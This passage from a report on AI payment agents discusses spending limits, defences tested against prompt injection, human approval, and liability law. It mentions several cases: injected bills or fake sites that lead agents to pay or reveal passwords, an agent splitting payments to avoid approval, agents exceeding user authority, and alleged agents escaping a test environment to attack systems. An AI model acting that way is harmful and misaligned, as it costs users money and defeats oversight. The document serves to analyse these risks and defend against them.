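| Also $3,000 total exposure | Hold a $3,000 position | $300 if the price falls 10% |

The daily limit has another weakness if it resets at midnight. The agent could pay out $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 two minutes later. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period prevents this, but the wallet then has to record when it made each payment, not just the total.

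The daily limit also doesn't account for borrowing. If the agent invests $2,000 without borrowing, a 10% fall would cost the client $200, but with borrowed money the loss would be larger. The wallet records the same 20 payments whether or not the agent borrows at the exchange, so it can't enforce the exposure limit by itself. Either the exchange has to check each order, or all orders have to go through software that tracks the agent's positions.

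An agent can lose money even within the exposure limit. If the exchange charges 0.1% on each trade, buying and selling a $3,000 position costs $6. An agent that did this 100 times a day would lose $600 without exceeding the limit. A fourth rule could block new trades once the account had lost $200. But if the agent has bet $3,000 on a price fall and the price rises by half, the position grows to $4,500 and the client loses $1,500, even though the agent places no new order. Software could close the position when the loss reached a set amount, though only at whatever price other traders were offering.

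### Experiments with rules outside the model

Researchers have tested external rules on LLM agents that can use more tools than just a wallet. A common test is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated e-mail, banking, travel and office-chat accounts. It includes prompt injections, such as a bill containing instructions for the agent to send money to another account.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that splits the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted material, such as a bill, and extracts the details the program needs, but it can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before each tool call. Text in the bill therefore can't add a new step to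 the program.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, while an unprotected system completed 84%. The rules may also block legitimate payments. If the wallet accepts only account numbers that the user typed, the agent can't pay a new supplier whose number appears only on the bill. CaMeL also doesn't stop planted text from misleading the user through a false summary, since that requires no forbidden use of a tool.

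Another system, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), leaves the agent unchanged and checks each request to use a tool. Its rules state which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. For example, a rule can limit a payment tool to certain recipients. In the first version of the paper, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 41.2% to 2.2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. An attack can still succeed if it uses a permitted tool with permitted inputs, such as an unnecessary payment to an approved supplier.

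*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested rules that consist of an event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and the checks took milliseconds.

None of these experiments involved real money, and a benchmark only tests the attacks its designers included. A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend under any attack, including those a benchmark leaves out. The experiments are more useful as evidence of how much work an agent can still do under tight rules.

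### Who writes the rules

Owners know what they want but may not know about token approvals or leverage. Wallet companies understand the technology, but their default limits have to suit everyone. Circle's default of 100 USDC a month is cautious for a business but may be a lot of money for a teenager. App developers have an incentive to request broad permissions.

A language model could turn the owner's wishes into rules. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were risky, but the rules caught only about 71% of the risky actions. That miss rate would be poor in finance, so a person should review the rules, which is at least quicker than reviewing every payment. The model also has to write the rules before the agent reads any untrusted text, or an attacker could influence the limits as well as the payments.

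Rules can become outdated. Citigroup loosened one of its limits during the pandemic and did not review it before its 2022 accident. An expiry date on the agent's key forces the owner to review the rules regularly. Cobo, another wallet company, locks an agent's spending limits once they take effect, so no one can loosen them in a hurry.

### Approval by a person

A person can judge things that no rule captures, such as whether a $900 invoice makes sense. But people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Debenedetti and colleagues also name user fatigue as a difficulty for CaMeL, which asks the user when a rule would block an action.

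The form of the request affects how people respond. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. The design of the warnings may not explain the whole gap, since the two browsers had different users, but people don't ignore every warning.

A spending cap lets an agent ask its owner for approval less often. Suppose an agent makes 300 payments a week, of which 30 are above $20 and three are above $200. If the agent needs approval for every payment above $20, the owner has to review 30 payments a week, but raising the threshold to $200 reduces that to three. The higher threshold is reasonable if a separate cap limits the total of all unapproved payments to, say, $1,000 a week, because the agent can't lose more than that in a week without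 asking.

An agent can avoid the approval threshold by splitting a payment into smaller ones. To prevent this, the account should require approval once the total paid to one recipient passes the threshold, and for the first payment to any new recipient. The owner should approve on a device the agent doesn't control, and the device should show the amount and recipient from the transaction itself, because a description written by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake.

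### Delay and escrow

When nobody can reverse a payment, a waiting period gives the owner time to catch a mistake. The wallet could hold any payment above $200 to a new recipient for 24 hours and notify the owner at once, so the owner can cancel before the money leaves. Delay suits invoices and large transfers better than trading, because a trade held for a day will go through at a different price. It also doesn't suit buying information that expires quickly, such as a one-cent price quote that is useless by the next day. A waiting period does nothing if the owner ignores the message.

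Escrow, in which a third party or a smart contract holds the money until delivery, suits purchases where the seller won't start work until they know the money is there. Someone still has to decide whether the delivery was good enough, and if the agent decides, it might release the money in response to a false delivery notice. The owner can make that decision themselves for larger purchases.

Changes that loosen the rules need a waiting period too. If a higher limit takes effect only after 24 hours, a thief who gets into the owner's e-mail can't raise the limit and empty the wallet right away. A lower limit or a revoked key should take effect immediately, so that the owner doesn't have to wait in an emergency, as Moonwell had to.

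## Payment law: who bears the loss when an agent goes wrong

A spending cap can limit the loss from an agent's mistake to £400, but somebody still has to bear that loss. The agent can't, because software is not a legal person, so it can't own anything or be sued. The loss has to fall on the customer, her bank, the merchant, the company that deployed the agent or the developer of the model. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the suggestion that an airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

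### Authorised and unauthorised payments

In payment law, who bears the loss depends first on whether the customer authorised the payment. Her bank normally has to refund a payment she didn't authorise, but if she did authorise it, she normally bears the loss unless some other rule protects her.

Britain and the EU have similar rules because Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 put the EU directive PSD2 into British law. A payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, a record that someone used her card or password does not necessarily prove that she consented. The bank must usually refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. After a theft she may have to bear the first £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU, but she can lose the full amount if she was grossly negligent with her password.

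In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The consumer's loss is limited to $50 if she reports a theft within two business days of learning about it. The limit rises to $500 after that, and she can lose more if she ignores her statements for over 60 days. Carelessness with a password does not raise these limits.

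Regulation E makes an exception for a consumer who gives another person access to her account. She is liable for that person's transfers, even those that go beyond her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The usual example is a relative who borrows a debit card. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so it is unsettled how the exception applies to software. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person with access. If the agent runs on the consumer's own computer, its payments might count as hers, and she would still bear the loss.

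### Strong customer authentication

British and EU banks must usually check a customer's identity in two ways when she pays online, a requirement called strong customer authentication. The checks must come from two of three categories: something only she knows (a password), something only she has (her phone) and something she is (a fingerprint). Her approval must also be specific to the amount and the payee.

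This is hard to do when an agent buys while the customer is away. If she asks on Monday for a hotel room as soon as the price drops below £400, there is no amount or payee for her to approve yet. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the FCA's board, concludes that the payment rules assume a human approver and are not ready for authority delegated in advance. Banks can skip the second check for some small payments and for payees the customer has marked as trusted, and a merchant can collect money under an authority she set up earlier. A signed mandate may be good evidence of what she wanted, but it doesn't replace the checks.

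A bank that skips a required check cannot make the customer bear any of the loss from an unauthorised payment, unless she acted fraudulently. Banks therefore have a strong reason to insist on the checks. However, an agent that has the customer's password and can read the codes sent to her phone could pass both checks without her.

### One payment of £400, four causes

**The agent misreads the request.** A customer asks an agent to book a hotel in Newcastle-under-Lyme, and it spends £400 on a non-refundable room in Newcastle upon Tyne. If she confirmed the payment in her banking app, she authorised it under all three sets of rules. If the agent paid without her confirmation, the answer in Britain and the EU depends on whether her agreement with the bank lets her consent through an agent. If it doesn't, she can argue that the payment was unauthorised, and the bank can reply that she broke its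 terms by sharing her login. In the United States, she would probably bear the loss because she gave the agent access and received a room.

Her contract with the hotel probably stands too. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing each step, and it allows such programs to form contracts even if nobody knew at the time. Under the official commentary, the program is a tool and its user is responsible for the results. The commentary also covers the possibility that programs will act autonomously, and leaves courts to adapt the definition to them.

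The same law lets an individual undo a mistake she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the mistake promptly and must not keep what she received. This helps a person who types 100 instead of 10 on a website, but it doesn't clearly help someone whose own agent made the mistake. British courts would have to rely on ordinary contract law. The *Quoine* judgment, which doesn't bind them, suggests that the hotel could keep the money if it had no reason to suspect an error.

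Consumer law sometimes provides a remedy where payment law does not. If the agent had bought £400 boots online, a British or EU consumer could normally cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. That right does not cover a hotel room booked for particular dates, and American federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping.

**A fraudster deceives the agent.** Text planted on a fake booking site could get the agent to reveal the customer's password. If the fraudster then uses it to transfer the £400 himself, the payment is unauthorised. If the text instead gets the agent to send the money, the customer loses the same amount but is much less likely to get a refund, because the bank can say that the instruction came from software she had allowed to use her account.

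Britain has an extra rule for scams in which the victim authorises a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers for most such losses up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving banks each bear half, so on a £400 payment the customer would get at least £300 back. But the rule applies when a fraudster deceives a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived only the customer's software. An ombudsman or a judge might treat deceiving the software as deceiving the customer, but the point is unsettled. Judge Clarke faced a similar difficulty in the Peraire-Bueno case, where the false signature went to a program.

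EU law has no general refund for authorised payments of this kind. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it doesn't. A customer who goes ahead despite the warning usually bears the loss. It is unclear whether a customer has been warned if the bank showed the warning only to her agent.

**A thief steals the credentials.** Suppose a thief breaks into the agent company's servers, finds a customer's bank login and sends himself £400. Neither the customer nor the agent made this payment, so it is unauthorised under British, EU and American law. A British or EU customer should get all of it back if she could not have detected the theft of her login before the payment. Her bank might argue that she was grossly negligent to give an agent her password, and if that argument succeeded, she would bear the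 whole loss. The FCA interprets gross negligence as a very significant degree of carelessness, and it isn't settled whether using a popular AI assistant as designed would qualify. An American customer would lose at most $50 if she reported the theft in time.

**The software is defective.** After an update, a customer's agent pays a £400 bill twice. The payee normally has to return the second payment because the customer didn't owe it, but she may struggle to recover it if the payee is abroad or insolvent. If the bank supplied the agent, she can hold the bank responsible. If another company supplied it, she has to claim against that company, because the bank correctly carried out the instruction it received. British law requires the company to provide its service with reasonable care and skill, and it can't exclude that duty entirely in a consumer contract.

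Product liability law is of little use here. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. American courts also generally leave such losses to contract law. The customer therefore depends on the agent company's terms, and that company depends on its terms with the model's developer.

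| Cause of the £400 loss | Britain | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misread the request | Probably the customer; unsettled if she didn't confirm the payment | Same as Britain | Probably the customer, if she gave the agent access |
| Fraudster deceived the agent into paying | Unsettled; the banks, if deceiving her agent counts as deceiving her | Usually the customer | Probably the customer, if she gave the agent access |
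| Thief stole the credentials | The bank, unless she was grossly negligent | The bank, unless she was grossly negligent | The bank, except for $50 or more depending on when she reports it |
| Defective software from another company | The customer, who can claim against that company | Same as Britain | Same, subject to the company's terms |

Businesses have less protection than consumers. Regulation E does not cover their accounts, and an American business may bear the loss from a transfer made by a thief if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. Larger British businesses can agree to give up much of the protection that consumers have.

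### American banks block outside agents

In October 2026 several large American banks decided not to let outside agents move customers' money. Between 13 and 20 October, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup disclosed that they did not let these agents log in to customers' accounts. Customers could still share balances and similar data through approved services that cannot make payments. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) links the timing of the banks' decision to the launch of Muse, a personal assistant from Meta.

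On 22 October, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, by Nair, Basil and colleagues at Reuters, reported that Morgan Stanley had also blocked outside agents. It cited an Axios report that some agents had attempted actions their users did not appear to have requested. A person familiar with Morgan Stanley said the bank had seen no such cases on its own platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that neither report confirmed any customer loss. Schwab blocked few attempts, between 10 and 20 a week according to its chief executive.

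An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions, and the bank may be unable to tell the two apart. If so, the bank has no separate record of what the agent did. This makes it hard to establish whether the customer or the agent made a disputed payment, let alone who should bear the loss.

Banks also had a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a household's money from a current account paying about 0.1% interest to an alternative paying between 3.3% and 5%, which would earn the customer at least $320 more a year on $10,000. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. Banks' security concerns may still be genuine, but their financial interest makes their refusal weaker evidence that agents are dangerous.

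Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November allow customers to use agents, but at their own risk. The terms count every payment an agent initiates as authorised and disclaim any duty to monitor the agent. JPMorgan Chase's terms from January 2027 forbid customers from giving agents access, and make a customer who does so responsible for everything the agent does.

These terms probably do not hold in every case. A person in the banking industry told Nair and colleagues that a payment cannot be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared her credentials. That fits the exception in Regulation E when the agent itself makes the payment. But the American statute behind Regulation E does not let consumers sign away their rights, so a bank's terms cannot make a thief's transfer authorised or remove the customer's right to end the agent's authority by notifying the bank. National Law Review advises banks to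 ensure they can act on such a notice, for example by replacing the customer's login details.

Mills predicted in July that if a bank could not tell who would be liable for an outside agent's mistake, it would ask the customer to confirm every step. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October that his bank was working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank was also developing rules for who would be liable. In China, by contrast, Alipay's own system for agent payments handled 120 million transactions in one week in February 2026, according to Mills.

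### Reform in Britain, the EU and the United States

The Mills Review recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a framework for trusted agents, covering customer consent, agent identity, control and liability. Britain has no register of companies that operate agents, so a bank that receives a request from an agent may have no reliable way to find out who is responsible for it. Mills prefers to develop the standards through open finance, a British project for sharing financial data with a customer's permission. He acknowledges that agents may become widespread before the standards are ready.

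The review asks for a clear allocation of liability but doesn't say who should pay for a mistaken payment. In its survey, 67% of respondents were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong, and only about two in five correctly identified the protection available when people use general AI tools for financial advice. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to keep its main rules on the duties of firms and senior managers, and to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

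On 14 July the Treasury published a plan for AI in finance, led by an executive from Starling Bank and another from Lloyds (techUK, *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, 2026). One of its ten recommendations is that government and industry develop a framework for agent payments. The framework would cover legal liability, "Know Your Agent" checks and standards for authentication between machines (Linklaters, 2026). The Treasury accepted the recommendations addressed to the government (HM Treasury, 2026).

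The rules have not been set yet. Under the plan, the Treasury would use an upcoming consultation to create the framework, including its liability rules, Retail Banker International reports. According to The Payments Association, the government had scheduled a consultation on modernising payment regulation for the second quarter of 2026.

EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on new payment rules in November 2025. The deal would require banks to refund customers who were tricked by someone pretending to be their bank. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it could have to repay the banks. The changes would help with some scams, but a customer whose agent acted on a fake message from her bank would still have to show that the refund rule covers her.

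In the United States, the main pending rule concerns access to account data. A 2024 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule would have required banks to share this data with companies their customers had authorised. A federal court in Kentucky blocked its enforcement, and in August 2026 the Bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. National Law Review says the open questions include who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. It also reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

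Other financial regulators have focused on how firms supervise their own agents. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA warns brokers that an agent may exceed the authority its user intended to give it. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk that also cover agents. Such rules may prevent some mistaken payments, but they don't determine who refunds the customer.

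### California's lawsuit and Arizona's investigation

Two American states have taken legal action over agents that may have entered computer systems without permission. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

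The case centres on an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The complaint, as summarised in Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026), alleges that about 700 agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and carried out some 17,600 actions over two and a half days. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The suit mentions financial institutions only as possible targets of future attacks, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

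Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She did not name the other companies or the banks. Reuters' *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that an investigation does not necessarily lead to charges. According to Infobae, nobody had disclosed what the agents did inside the banks or whether they affected any customers.

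If an agent entered a customer's account without her involvement and moved £400, she would be in much the same position as after a theft. Her bank would normally refund her and could then try to recover the money from the company behind the agent. A criminal case would be harder, because computer intrusion offences usually require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If nobody told the agent to enter the account, prosecutors would have to show what the people running it knew, a problem that also arose in *Quoine*.

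### Who should pay

Wells Fargo's terms put the loss on the customer. The best argument for this is that she chose the agent, gave it access and knows what she asked for. Putting the loss on her also discourages careless instructions and false claims that an agent misunderstood. But she can't inspect the model or fix its faults, and she may not have been able to foresee the mistake.

British regulators hold that an organisation remains responsible for the agents it deploys. This works well for a bank or a shop with its own agent. But when a consumer uses a technology company's assistant, each could claim that the other deployed it, since the company designed the assistant and decided which tools it could use, and the customer chose to connect it to her bank account.

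California is suing to hold OpenAI responsible as a developer, but the suit is a weak guide to ordinary payments because OpenAI was testing its own agents, which made it both developer and deployer. The suit would not resolve whether a developer should pay when another company builds a shopping agent on the developer's model and a customer gives that agent a bad instruction.

GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) argues for keeping accountability with regulated banks and payment companies, which must treat customers fairly and handle their complaints. GoCardless is a payment company and would benefit if agents used regulated bank payments instead of cards. Its argument still has some force, because a customer who loses £400 needs a company she can find and a complaints procedure she can afford.

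Liability can also be shared or insured. Britain's scam rule already splits the cost between two banks, even if neither caused the loss. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but opposed giving the systems legal personality. The European Commission later proposed a narrower liability law without compulsory insurance, then withdrew it in 2025.

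Insurance could be cheap if mistakes are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10 million payments a year, and one in 10,000 results in a loss of £400. The premium would have to cover £400,000 in losses, or 4p per payment, plus the insurer's costs. Basing the premium on the company's record would give the company a reason to reduce mistakes that a flat premium would not. But an insurer can't easily price the risk of a fault that makes thousands of agents fail on the same day.

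The most practical arrangement for consumers is probably for the bank or the agent's provider to refund the customer first and then recover the money from whoever caused the loss. Banks already do something similar when credentials are stolen. They would reasonably object to refunding mistakes by agents they had never approved, so the duty to refund should apply only when the agent uses a channel the bank has agreed to. A small excess, like the one in Britain's scam rule, would discourage customers from giving careless instructions.

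### Can sanctions deter software?

A court can give the people who train an agent a reason to change it. A common objection to relying on the law is that sanctions cannot deter software, since an agent has no money of its own or liberty to lose. Some programs do respond to penalties, as the simulated traders of Dou and colleagues did, but only if the people who train them make the penalty part of what the programs learn from.

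The company in the insurance example loses £400,000 a year to mistakes if it has to refund its customers. Suppose an extra check would cost £100,000 a year and prevent three-quarters of the mistakes.

| Who bears the losses | What the company saves with the check | Net result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Nothing | Loses £100,000 |
| The company, and every customer gets a refund | £300,000 | Gains £200,000 |
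| The company, but only one customer in five claims | £60,000 | Loses £40,000 |

So liability can deter the company even though the agent has no information about it. The last row also shows why automatic refunds matter. Few people will sue over £400, so without automatic refunds the company would expect few claims and have little financial reason to pay for the check.

The size of a public penalty matters for the same reason. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as a violation, or $44 million if it counted each of the 17,600 alleged actions in the Hugging Face attack. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests its models could matter more than either sum. California is also asking for such an order (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing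 OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

Deterrence works poorly when the deployer has little to lose. A company with £50,000 in the bank cannot refund £400,000, so it may ignore most of the risk, and someone who runs an agent from an anonymous crypto wallet may expect never to pay. Compulsory insurance or a deposit would help if the amount at stake were large enough. The amount staked on the Peraire-Bueno brothers' validator was too small to deter them.

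Deterrence doesn't help much against a risk that nobody has noticed. Knight Capital had not connected its position limit to its router, even though it bore its own trading losses. Liability can also deter too much. A bank that must pay for every mistake by an outside agent, and earns nothing from the agent's successes, will probably block it, even for customers who would accept the risk.
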